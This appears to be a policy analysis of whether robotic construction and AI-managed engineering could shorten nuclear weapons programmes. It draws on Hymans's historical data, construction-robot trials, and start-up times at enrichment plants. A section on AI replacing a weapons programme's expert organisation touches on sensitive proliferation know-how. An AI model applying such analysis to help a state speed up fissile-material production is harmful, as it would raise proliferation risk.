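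Critical-path calculations can make a schedule look too short even when the estimate for each task is fair. Suppose the library's building and its bookcases each have an even chance of being ready by week 10. The fitters need both, so they have only a one in four chance of being able to start by then if the two are independent. A large plant has many points where work can't start until several tasks are finished. A calculation that gives every task a single fixed duration misses this effect, so the real project will tend to finish later than planned.

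A four-to-six-month estimate is shorter than the historical durations partly because it leaves out the years in which a state trains its engineers, settles on a design and collects parts. Most of the historical durations run from the decision to build or the first digging, so they include some of that work. Even New Labs, which Pakistan began after years of studies, took eight to twelve times the Oak Ridge estimate to build.

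But the historical durations are not minimums either. A well-prepared state in a hurry could probably have taken much less than the four years New Labs took. It is hard to say how much less, because nobody has published a case in which a government had the design, staff, parts and fuel all ready and then built as fast as it could.

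## Why weapons programmes became slower after 1970

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, even though the knowledge and tools they needed had spread widely since the 1940s. Of the 17 projects he compared, all seven that governments began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years. Robots could reverse the slowdown if a shortage of workers caused it, but most explanations scholars have proposed concern management, politics or foreign pressure.

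### The 17 projects

Hymans started from a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, which separates states that pursued the bomb from states that only explored the idea. He kept only the states that pursued it, meaning those whose leaders had decided on a dedicated effort, and so left out Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan.

He also removed Argentina, where his own research had found no weapons project, and added Syria, whose suspected project became known only in 2007. He counted Yugoslavia because its president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974. He moved the date of North Korea's success to its 2009 test because he judged the 2006 attempt a failure.

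Each project's duration runs from the decision to seek the bomb to the first successful test, or to the first working weapons if the state did not test. If the state gave up, the duration runs to that date.

| Project | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
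| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Uncertain | 26 when Hymans wrote |
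| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

The fall in the success rate is hard to attribute to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the probability that the seven earliest would all have succeeded is about 1 in 160. The evidence that successful projects became slower is much weaker, because it rests on three cases. One of them, South Africa's, was faster than every earlier project except the American and Soviet ones.

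Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", though he notes that other lists show the same trends. He counts 15 years for Israel's project, ending in 1973, but a participant's testimony puts the country's first devices in June 1967. Using the earlier date would lower the average for the early projects from about seven and a half years to just under seven, which slightly widens the gap he found between early and later projects.

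### Why these are not construction times

The period counted as a weapons programme can begin years after work on its plant started, or end years after the plant first produced weapons material. South Africa's five-year period begins in 1974, three or four years after it broke ground at the Y-Plant. Pakistan's 18-year period ends in 1990, four to seven years after it first made weapons-grade uranium. North Korea's 29-year period ends 16 years after American intelligence estimated that it had already separated more than enough plutonium for one bomb.

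South Africa took about 4 years to produce its first highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, Pakistan took 11 to 14, and North Korea took at most 13 if the American estimate was right. By this measure, the average is at most about ten years instead of 17. The early projects would also look shorter, so some of the slowdown may remain. But much of the extra time in Pakistan and North Korea came after they had the material, when building a plant faster could no longer have helped.

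### Interference from above

Hymans blames management for the slowdown. He argues that scientists and engineers do demanding work well when they have enough resources, control their own working methods and feel committed to the project. Leaders destroy this professionalism, he says, when they settle technical questions by command or prefer loyal staff to competent ones.

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), traces this behaviour to the type of state, using terms from the sociologist Max Weber. A "legal-rational" state has strong institutions that restrain leaders from meddling in technical work. A "neopatrimonial" state depends on a strongman's personal rule and has few such restraints. Most early projects were in states nearer the legal-rational type, and most later ones were in states nearer the neopatrimonial type.

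China looks like an exception because it was poor, isolated and in turmoil under Mao Zedong, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political reliability and protected his staff. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent leading scientists to work on pig farms. China's nuclear submarine project, which was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, suffered badly.

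Hymans contrasts this with Iraq, which spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Its scientists had eagerly taken up Saddam Hussein's order for a bomb after Israel's 1981 air strike, but Hymans says that years of distrustful and domineering treatment wore down their morale. *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) summarises the turning point in Hymans's account, which came in May 1987 when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, took over the programme, abruptly changed its enrichment method and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines.

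### Disputes over Iraq and the Soviet Union

Two reviewers challenged this explanation in a roundtable on the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam had largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they had made little progress. He blamed the authoritarian style of the project's chief scientist, and faulted Hymans for ignoring Iraq's shortage of technical staff and weak industry. He also asked why Iraq had succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons under the same ruler.

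Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and fieldwork, disagrees with Hymans more directly. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she writes that scientists ran both programmes mostly without interference. The rulers had too little oversight, because they knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what their scientists chose to tell them. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a Stanford University summary of her research, adds that weak institutions make micromanagement very difficult.

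Hymans argues that Kamel's takeover stifled the Iraqi project, whereas Braut-Hegghammer writes that the project began to make some progress after the restructuring. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans considers this implausible, partly because Saddam seems to have given up on his scientists before the invasion. It is therefore unclear whether Iraq's scientists needed more freedom or closer supervision, but either way the main problem was how the state organised their work.

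Matthew Fuhrmann, the other critic in the roundtable, cited the Soviet Union as a counterexample, since he classed it as neopatrimonial but it ran the second-fastest project in history. He also thought Hymans had dismissed leaders' determination too quickly, since the United States built its bomb during a world war. Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny" and that exceptional people can overcome them. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because he can credit any success in a badly governed state to an exceptional manager.

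Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, statistically modelled when governments decided to speed up their weapons programmes, using every known programme. Governments whose nuclear agencies were more independent were more likely to do so, and those with weaker civilian control over the military were less likely. This supports the view that expert autonomy matters, but it doesn't show that autonomous experts worked more efficiently, because the model only covers decisions to accelerate.

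Koch's work also suggests that some slow programmes were slow by choice. Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, then slowed down in 1989 because its leaders thought they already had enough to deter an attack. Hymans's measure of how long Pakistan's programme took includes time after this slowdown.

### Export controls, inspections and sabotage

Hymans gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only limited credit for the slowdown, although it came into force in 1970, the year he uses to divide his cases. He argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and that the IAEA and Western intelligence services missed the scale of Iraq's project until after the 1991 Gulf War. The slowdown was already well under way by then.

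But foreign pressure could work before inspections did. In the 1970s France cancelled its reprocessing contract with Pakistan, and the United States forced Taiwan to redirect its nuclear research. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Andrew Coe argued that the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to stop other states from getting the bomb. Koch also came to give outside conditions more weight. The Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024) reports that her later book credits them equally with factors inside the state.

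Technology controls look less convincing as a general explanation. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had acquired the machines with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that technology had stopped being a barrier by the 1980s and that the remaining difficulty was knowing how to run a research and development programme. He said that institutional weaknesses had held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that export controls could make such weaknesses worse.

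Kemp's finding is also evidence against a general shortage of labour, at least for developing the machines. Equipping a whole plant with them takes more people, and his study doesn't establish whether those people were scarce.

The risk of detection that Miller describes may slow a programme even when inspectors find nothing, because it gives leaders a reason to be cautious. This effect is hard to measure, since a government that pauses out of fear leaves much the same record as one that pauses for lack of parts.

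The evidence that sabotage delays programmes is clearer but covers fewer cases. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* groups sabotage with air strikes, cyberattacks and assassinations as means of preventing or delaying a weapons programme. An Israeli strike set back Syria's project in 2007, and the Stuxnet worm disrupted Iran's centrifuges, but both came too late to explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Attacks can also speed up a programme, as in Iraq after 1981. Hymans cites reports that the killing of a young Iranian chemical engineer led many students to switch to nuclear subjects.

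### Deliberate delay and a different mix of states

Some states deliberately stop short of building a bomb, which analysts call hedging. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, found that states able to make fissile material have tended to delay or forgo weapons. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a nuclear programme can bring political benefits even without a bomb, for instance because rivals fear that an attack would push the state to build one.

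Hymans tried to exclude hedgers by counting only dedicated weapons projects. Hedging is therefore a better explanation for why so few capable states have nuclear weapons than for why committed states failed to build them. The two groups are hard to separate, though, because a government can start out committed and later decide that being close to a bomb is enough.

The mix of states also changed, with most early projects in industrial countries and most later ones in developing countries. Hymans accepts this and attributes the slowdown to institutions, but the early group also had more factories and engineers. He argues that money was not the problem, because the states that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than the states that succeeded. That comparison doesn't rule out industrial weakness, since oil revenue can raise income per person in a country such as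 Libya or Iraq without giving it a machine-tool industry.

The remaining question is whether the plants themselves took longer to build. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants constructed between 1939 and 2012. It includes each plant's construction and operation dates, whether it received foreign help and whether it may have been secret, so researchers could compare building times before and after 1970 for secret and open plants separately.

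The trends published with an earlier version of the list, which covered 241 plants in 31 countries, concern the number of plants, not how long each took. Builders eventually finished most of the plants they started, whereas most weapons projects begun after 1970 failed. This suggests that many programmes stalled either before serious construction or for reasons unrelated to it. The evidence is limited because the list includes many civil plants, small laboratories and plants built by established nuclear powers.

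### What robots could speed up

Each explanation implies a different benefit from robotic construction.

| What set the pace | What robotic construction would change |
|---|---|
| Too few builders and technicians | A large saving, if robots can also do the fit-out |
| Interference or poor oversight | Little, though mistakes in construction would be quicker to correct |
| Export controls | Little, unless the state can also make the equipment |
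| Fear of discovery | Less time exposed during construction, but no change to a political decision to pause |
| Sabotage | Faster rebuilding, but no replacement for lost experts |
| Hedging | Nothing while leaders prefer to wait |
| Weak industry | Some help, if robots can also replace missing factory skills |

Libya comes closest to a real shortage of people. Braut-Hegghammer reports that it could not train enough scientists and engineers and hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977. Staff couldn't repair broken equipment, and they left other equipment unopened for fear that the unreliable electricity supply would damage it. Libya later bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan's network, but much of it was still in packing crates when the IAEA came to remove it. A robotic workforce might have unpacked and installed the equipment,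 but it would still have needed a steady power supply and someone who could tell whether the work had been done correctly.

Extra construction labour would probably have saved less time in Iraq. A workforce that builds quickly can recover faster when a leader changes the plan, but it can also build the wrong plant sooner.

Robots might have the largest effect in a state with good management and strong industry, because it has the fewest other obstacles. In the roundtable on Hymans's book, Michael Chase inferred that American allies such as Japan and South Korea would be among the most likely to succeed quickly if they ever sought the bomb. Faster construction could also make hedging more attractive. A government that can build a plant in a year can put off the decision for longer than one that needs five, so its programme might look slow until it commits.

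### Whether AI could replace the expert organisation

Robots that only carry out instructions would not solve the management problem. AI systems that could also plan and coordinate the work and diagnose faults would be a bigger change, because they could replace some of the expert staff whom bad governments lose or misuse.

Part of Hymans's theory depends on human reactions that an AI system might not have. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to train in Western laboratories, and thousands of its scientists and engineers later emigrated. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed and campaigned against the bomb. An AI system would not move abroad for a better career, and its work would not depend on national pride.

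Political leaders would still set the goals, and they could overrule a machine as easily as a scientist. They would also have to judge whether to trust it. Kampani argued that rulers lack the knowledge to judge their own experts, and that secrecy makes this worse by keeping out independent reviewers. In Argentina, President Juan Perón backed the physicist Ronald Richter for years and announced to the world that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. It later emerged that Richter had misread his own experiment. A leader who can't tell a good physicist from a bad one may also struggle to recognise a plausible but mistaken plan from an AI system.

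Researchers could gather evidence on this from civil plants that use unfamiliar processes, by comparing projects in which AI systems do most of the engineering management with similar projects run by conventional teams. The most informative measure would be the time from a finished building to reliable operation, because that is when unforeseen faults appear. Faster design work alone would be weak evidence of a faster start-up.

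A good result at a well-run company would show that AI can stand in for scarce experts, but not that it can succeed under a bad government. To test that, researchers would need projects whose owners change their orders, punish bad news or have a long record of failure. If AI-managed projects finished on time under those owners too, poor management would slow weapons programmes much less than it did in Hymans's cases.

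## What civil construction shows about robots and building speed

Construction robots have so far saved more labour than time. At Japanese dams, a few people now supervise fleets of driverless machines, but the published gains in speed or productivity are about 5% and 10%. Some small robots finish a single task in half the usual time or less, but this shortens a project only if other work is waiting for that task. Conventional crews have taken the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, and electricity supply often delays such projects more than labour does.

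### Earthmoving

In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, began running excavators with empty cabs on projects in Texas and Nevada. According to *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), the machines clear earth and do the rough digging that comes before foundations. A machine that gets stuck calls a person for help. Bedrock had spent the previous year testing on working sites under human supervision, and it has not yet run excavators, bulldozers and trucks together.

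ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* describes an earlier Bedrock project with the contractor Sundt at a factory site. The autonomous excavators had moved more than 65,000 of the about 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock that Sundt planned to move. Sundt's project manager said they accounted for about 10% of machine use. People drove the trucks that the excavators loaded.

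Neither project shows that a site finished sooner. Bedrock says its excavators are approaching human productivity, measured in cubic yards per shift, but The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that schedule savings have yet to be demonstrated. A machine slightly slower than a human operator could finish first by working longer hours, depending on how often it stopped for help. Bedrock says only that remote intervention is rare.

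Rocky ground is harder for autonomous machines. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) describes 40 trials in which an autonomous excavator tried to remove boulders. It succeeded in 70% of them, compared with 83% for a human operator with about 300 hours of experience. With small rocks in hard soil, the rates were 50% and 80%. The machine struggled to recover when debris built up around a rock, whereas the operator repositioned the bucket. Bedrock estimates that an excavator takes five years or more to master, so an expert would probably have done better than this operator.

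### Dams and tunnels

Dam sites are a good place for automation. According to *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook from Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT), they suit trials of new methods because crews repeat similar tasks over a very large area.

The contractor Kajima has automated the most work at Naruse Dam in northern Japan. Driverless trucks, bulldozers and rollers there carried, spread and compacted a mixture of cement, sand and gravel. Kajima engineers 出石 and 浜本 (2024) report in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* that three controllers working in shifts ran 14 machines day and night. The controllers sat 400 km from the dam, according to Iwate Prefecture's *美しい県土づくりNEWS* (2025). Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025) gives a ratio of one controller for up to seven trucks.

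People still did the irregular work, such as shaping the dam's sloping edges with a remotely controlled excavator. Engineers also had to convert ordinary machines to run automatically because manufacturers did not sell suitable ones.

In May 2023 Naruse set a national monthly record by placing 281,000 cubic metres of material, beating its own record from the previous October. Before Naruse, the record was from the construction of Kurobe Dam in 1960. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because Naruse is a different type of dam and also had a high-capacity conveyor to feed the trucks.

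A record month is also a poor guide to the length of a project. Naruse's total volume is 4.85 million cubic metres, which would take about 17 months to place at the record pace. But snow stops the work every winter, and *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam* (Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto, 2025) gives the placing season as mid-April to mid-November. Kajima was using automated machines in earnest from 2020, and a newsletter from the Naruse Dam JV (2025), the group of companies building the dam, indicates that they finished placing the mixture in 2024. Over those five seasons, the average pace was about half the record at best.

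Automating a tower crane that pours concrete at the same dam let Kajima cut each cycle by about 30 seconds on average and raise placing speed by about 5%, according to the Japanese trade site DRONE.jp. An operator still watches the crane. At an earlier dam in Mie Prefecture, the contractor Obayashi used robots to pour concrete, polish surfaces and raise the moulds. Global Construction Review reports that productivity had increased by only about 10%, partly because people monitored and guided the machines.

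Automation can slow a task down at first. At Asuwagawa Dam, an automated system makes, carries and pours concrete with fewer staff. But 粂 and 長谷川 report in *ダム建設現場におけるi-Construction 2.0* that the automated cable crane has not matched the speed of skilled operators, who are better at stopping the load from swinging. Engineers are now shortening the cycle a few seconds at a time.

荒木's *自律型コンクリート打設システムに挑戦したDX実証実験* describes a trial at Shin-Maruyama Dam in which one manager oversaw about ten machines, but only four ran by themselves. Much of a fleet described as automated may therefore still have drivers. In another trial, a control system cut the sideways swing of a crane's bucket from about 4.6 metres to 0.3 metres. The project has not yet linked the crane with the machine that compacts the concrete, and its published results cover feasibility and staffing, not time saved.

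There is less evidence on tunnels. Báo Xây dựng's *Japan’s Kajima begins testing of fully-automated tunnel excavation* (2021) reports that Kajima has started a full-scale experiment to automate the whole sequence from drilling to blasting, but gives no measured result.

### Printed moulds for a reactor project

In the best-known nuclear example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the reactor company Kairos Power and the builder Barnard Construction printed moulds for concrete shielding columns for the Hermes demonstration reactor. Conventional steel or wood moulds are slow to make when the shape is complicated. The printed moulds were made of plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, in sections about ten feet square that crews stacked three high.

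Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *3D printing reshapes construction for nuclear energy* says that 3D printing lets crews make complex parts in days instead of weeks. TechRadar's *3D printing and AI will bring in 'new era of nuclear construction'* puts the time at 14 days, compared with several weeks by conventional methods. Both figures come from the laboratory, which has an interest in the method's success, and neither source describes a matched column built conventionally.

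Workers assembled the moulds and poured the concrete by hand, so the saving came from printing better moulds in a factory. 3D Printing Industry reports that early large prints warped badly until engineers added carbon fibre, which also let them print 100 pounds an hour instead of 40.

The columns were a demonstration for later parts of the reactor building, and the partners planned another 18 months of work on moulds and related methods.

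### Robots inside buildings

Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success so far. The table gives examples from about 2021. Robot makers and contractors supplied the figures, and several are estimates for a planned job.

| Task | Usual method | With the robot | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
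| Drilling ceilings | 300 holes a day by three crews | 500 holes a day | An operator to move the robot between zones |
| Marking 600 positions on the ground | 57 hours | 5½ hours | An operator, with few interventions |
| Tying steel reinforcement | Six workers | Same daily output | Two workers |
| Moving materials indoors | 125 tons a day | 210 tons a day, over two shifts | An operator, plus two labourers by day instead of five |
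| Finishing plasterboard walls | Crew of five | Half the time | Five to seven workers and an operator |
| Lifting scaffolding parts | Ten workers | 78% longer | Four workers |

Across these and four other machines, the median speed-up was 1.4 times. The average was higher, at 2.3 times, in large part because the marking robot was about ten times as fast as the usual method. The median is a better guide to what a builder could expect from an unfamiliar robot.

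A fast robot can also sit idle while it waits for people to do their part. The tying robot has to stay behind the crew that lays the steel, so on one bridge it would have worked only one or two days a week.

Robots have made less progress with pipework, wiring and installing equipment, which take up much of a fit-out. Welding is a partial exception because much of it can move to a workshop. The Robot Report, the trade site that carried Oitzman's article, reports that the company Tate has deployed 58 robotic welding arms across several facilities. Welding is easier to automate in a workshop because parts arrive in a predictable position, so the robot doesn't have to reach each joint in a half-finished building.

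General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* (Stanton, 2026) reports a contractor's plan to use four-legged robots but gives no measured gain. A similar robot saved no time when it scanned two furnished floors of an office building. A person first had to walk it through the area, and the clutter slowed it down. Humanoid robots have even less of a record on building sites, and no published schedule gain for them compares with the figures for drilling or marking.

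### How fast conventional crews can build

AI data centres are a useful benchmark because their owners will pay heavily for speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them through satellite images and permits, reports in *AI data centers* that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. According to Quartz (2026), the fastest of the 2026 projects, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, was intended to reach a gigawatt of capacity (about the output of a large nuclear power plant) in 12 months.

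Ordinary projects are slower. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts the shell alone at 18 to 24 months in most American markets. This is compatible with Epoch AI's shorter times, which run only until part of a site first operates, although building may continue for years afterwards. Epoch AI's list also consists of exceptional projects with unusually large budgets.

Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for the fit-out, from a finished roof to first operation, while crews complete the interior, install the computers and connect the network. It assumes this figure when it has no better information about a site, and estimates a later date if cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. Robots would still find this pace hard to beat, since human crews can apparently equip a large, repetitive building in about five months when the equipment is available.

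Prefabrication can shorten the work on site much further. In early 2020, thousands of people working around the clock assembled the Huoshenshan hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, largely from factory-made units. Factories had developed the units and learned to make them before those ten days began, so the project is not evidence of how quickly anyone could design and equip an unfamiliar facility.

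### Sources of speed and their limits

Robots could save time by working longer hours, working in larger numbers or making fewer mistakes. These effects differ in size, and each has its own limits.

#### Working continuously

A site with one eight-hour shift could in theory triple its working hours, but a site that already runs day and night can't add any. For example, the indoor transport robots in the table took 50% longer than people to move the same load, but raised the daily total 68% by working a second shift.

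Weather, maintenance and materials all reduce this gain. Kajima's tower crane can work through fog that would hamper a human operator, but snow still closes the site for five months of the year. Concrete also needs time to harden, and the middle of a thick block heats up as it does so. At Asuwagawa, crews chill the ingredients in summer because a large temperature difference between the inside and the surface can crack the dam. A robot that poured faster would still have to keep that difference small.

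Better materials sometimes save more time than faster machines. The wall-finishing robot halved the time for its task largely because its makers used a different plastering technique that shortened drying.

#### Working in parallel

Adding machines speeds up construction as long as they have room and a steady supply of material. Kajima's planning software can schedule about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks over 12 hours, and it finds a good plan in about ten minutes. Kajima's trucks avoid losing time turning round by reversing for up to 600 metres across the dam, which would be very difficult for human drivers.

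Few other building sites have that much space. Inside a building, crews for different trades often take turns in the same room. The ceiling-drilling robot partly avoided this problem by drilling the holes for three trades in one pass. Even so, the schedule for the task fell by only a fifth, although daily output rose by two thirds.

Speeding up one machine may also just shift the delay to another part of the work. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (2026) makes this point about excavators and dump trucks, which have to keep pace with each other. At Asuwagawa, a new conveyor could carry 180 cubic metres of concrete an hour but averaged about 100, because work stopped when crews rearranged the pouring area. The conveyor still helped by freeing two cable cranes for other jobs.

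#### Making fewer mistakes

In the comparisons behind the table, crews normally redid about 10% of their work, and the robots cut this to about 5%. If correcting a fault takes as long as doing the job properly, that saves around a twentieth of the time. The saving could be larger when a mistake goes unnoticed until other crews have built on it. For example, a wrongly marked floor can put every later installation in the wrong place.

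Robots can also repeat a mistake quickly and consistently. The boulder trials show that their accuracy in a predictable task may not carry over to an irregular one.

#### Waiting for power and equipment

The longest delays at data centres often come from waiting for grid connections and electrical equipment rather than from construction. Lovely reports that developers in the United States wait four years on average for a grid connection, and seven years for a large one in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive. With a four-year wait for a connection, a developer that applied for power on the day it began a two-year shell would have a finished building without power for two years. Faster construction would only make the building sit without power for longer.

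The largest projects can avoid part of this delay by securing power beforehand or generating it on site. Epoch AI also counts from the first visible work, so its durations exclude any earlier wait.

In a September 2026 survey of American contractors that The Rundown cites, 42% reported delays because they or their subcontractors were short of workers. Robots could help those contractors most, but the survey does not show how long the delays were or whether they pushed back completion.

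A simple formula shows how much the untouched work matters. If robots speed up a share *p* of the critical path by a factor *s*, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

**remaining time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s**

| Share of the critical path that robots speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 19% | 10% |

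These illustrative figures assume that the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, stays the same. They show that widening the range of tasks robots can do eventually matters more than making them faster. Robots that doubled the speed of 90% of the critical path would save as much time as robots that did half of it ten times as fast.

### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Some forecasters expect a much larger change than today's robots suggest. They argue that once AI systems can design and manage industrial projects, and robots can do the physical work, the supply of labour will stop depending on the number of people. Robots could build the factories that make more robots. If *d* is the time they need to double their own number, then after *t* years:

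**number of robots = starting number × 2^(t ÷ d)**

After five years, the workforce would be 32 times as large if it doubled every year, but about three times as large if it doubled every three years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*, which nobody can yet measure because no group of robots builds and supplies its own factory.

The argument also assumes that governments approve the new plants quickly, that owners keep reinvesting the robots' output, and that robots can do nearly every necessary job, including mining, power supply and repairs.

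Data centres offer some support. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, with people doing most of the construction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh asks whether that is physically feasible and notes that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover three years of capital spending by TSMC, which makes its chips. Money for more factories may therefore be easier to find than the power, equipment and trained people to run them.

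Adding a gigawatt of data centre capacity a week would be about ten times the pace of 2026, when Quartz expected five data centres of that size to come online. If each took 12 months to build, developers would need about 52 under construction at once. An industry can grow rapidly by starting more projects without finishing each one sooner, so a forecast of rapid growth does not by itself imply short building times.

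Rapid growth can also lengthen the wait for scarce inputs. The typical wait for a grid connection in the United States rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more as data centres became larger and applications multiplied. Sceptics expect similar bottlenecks throughout a fast-growing economy, because the slowest essential input limits everything that depends on it.

Supporters of the forecast can point out that many of these waits are queues. A transformer with a three-year delivery time takes less than three years to make, and robots could build more transformer factories, so today's delivery times may not be permanent. But those factories would have to be built first, and they would need their own machinery, power and permits. Extra labour would do even less to speed up the hardening of concrete or lengthy tests, such as those during commissioning.

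### Civil works and fit-out

Good evidence shows that a few people can supervise many machines on a large, repetitive civil works site, but direct evidence that robots speed up construction is weaker. The gains of 5% and 10% at Japanese dams apply to a crane and to one site's productivity, and neither measures how much faster a whole project was finished. If robots did half of the critical path at the median speed-up of 1.4 times, they would shorten a project by about 14%. A larger reduction is plausible where crews now work a single shift and have plenty of space, but it is an extrapolation until a contractor finishes comparable projects with and without robots.

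For fit-out, the measured gains come from separate tasks such as drilling, marking and finishing walls. Some are larger than the gains in heavy construction, but these tasks are only a small part of the work. None of the measurements covers robots installing and connecting a building's main equipment from start to finish. The claim that general-purpose robots could halve fit-out time is therefore based on what they are expected to do rather than on results from a completed building.

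Data centres would be a good place to test robotic installation, because the work is repetitive and the owners care about every week. The most useful study would compare the time from finished roof to first operation at several sites where robots did most of the installation with the time at similar sites where people did. Researchers would also need to know when the equipment and power became available, or they could credit the robots with time saved by a prompt delivery.

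## What licensed nuclear plants show about testing, start-up and accumulation

Outsiders rarely see what happens at a secret plant between the end of construction and steady production. Licensed plants leave a better record because regulators publish their approvals and companies announce each stage. Usable dates are available for three enrichment plants that opened after 2009 and for Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. The part of testing with known dates took about four months at one enrichment plant and about 16 months at another. Rokkasho began tests with used fuel in 2006 and is still unfinished. Once a plant works, it may take anywhere from less than a day to most of a year to make a significant quantity, depending on its size.

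| Plant | Construction start | First operation | Full output | Start to first operation | First operation to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico | August or December 2006 | June 2010 | 2012 (first phase) | 3½–4 years | 1½–2½ years |
| Georges Besse II, France | Under way by December 2009 | April 2011 (commercial) | 2016 | No firm date | About 5 years |
| Centrus, Ohio | 2019 | October 2023 | No firm date | About 4 years | No firm date |
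| Rokkasho, Japan | 1993 | 2006 (tests with used fuel) | Half of design capacity planned for the year from April 2030 | 13 years | At least 24 years |

### Three enrichment plants

Urenco, a European enrichment company, built the New Mexico plant in three phases. Urenco USA's *Our history* dates the start of construction to December 2006, while *NRC Approves New Uranium Enrichment Facility* (2010) dates the ground-breaking to August 2006. Operators first fed uranium into the machines on 25 June 2010 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2010), 42 or 46 months after work began, depending on the source. The first phase reached full capacity in 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Celebrations at US centrifuge plant*. The second phase more than doubled that capacity.

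Urenco's plant started producing enriched uranium in June 2010, but Urenco didn't complete its first delivery to a customer until March 2012. An analyst who dated the plant's success from that delivery would be 21 months late.

The French plant is the best-documented case of a long start-up that went to plan. *Rotation Of First Centrifuge Cascade At Georges Besse II* (Dalton, 2009) reported that the plant's owner, Areva (whose fuel business is now called Orano), announced on 9 December 2009 that the first cascade of centrifuges had begun to turn. Areva then tested the cascade and opened the plant in December 2010. Commercial operation began in April 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Georges Besse II expansion begins*. That was about 16 months after the first cascade began to turn.

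The plant reached full capacity in 2016, which Areva's *Enrichment* (2017) describes as on schedule. World Nuclear News' *Initial GB-II cascade undergoing tests* explains that the modular design let the first cascade operate while crews installed others. The five years from commercial operation to full capacity were therefore mostly spent installing more cascades, and a smaller plant of the same type would have reached full output much sooner.

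Centrus, an American company, built a far smaller plant in Ohio, with only 16 centrifuges, that makes fuel for advanced reactors. The fuel is enriched to just under 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Construction began in 2019, and Centrus Energy's *Centrus Begins Enrichment Operations in Ohio* (2023) announced the start of enrichment on 11 October 2023. The Ohio plant took about as long to reach first operation as the $5 billion New Mexico plant, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to how long a first unit takes.

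### Licensing delays and technical delays

A government building in secret would not apply for a licence, so any comparison must exclude the time that regulators took. This is easy for the New Mexico plant, because most of the licensing came before construction. Urenco's American subsidiary applied in December 2003, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the licence in June 2006, according to NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*. NRC staff finished their review after 18 months, and the favourable hearing decisions that the licence required came later.

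These two and a half years came before the construction period, so the 42 months don't include them. The last approval also added little time. Urenco inaugurated the plant on 2 June 2010, received permission to operate on 10 June and fed in the first uranium 15 days later.

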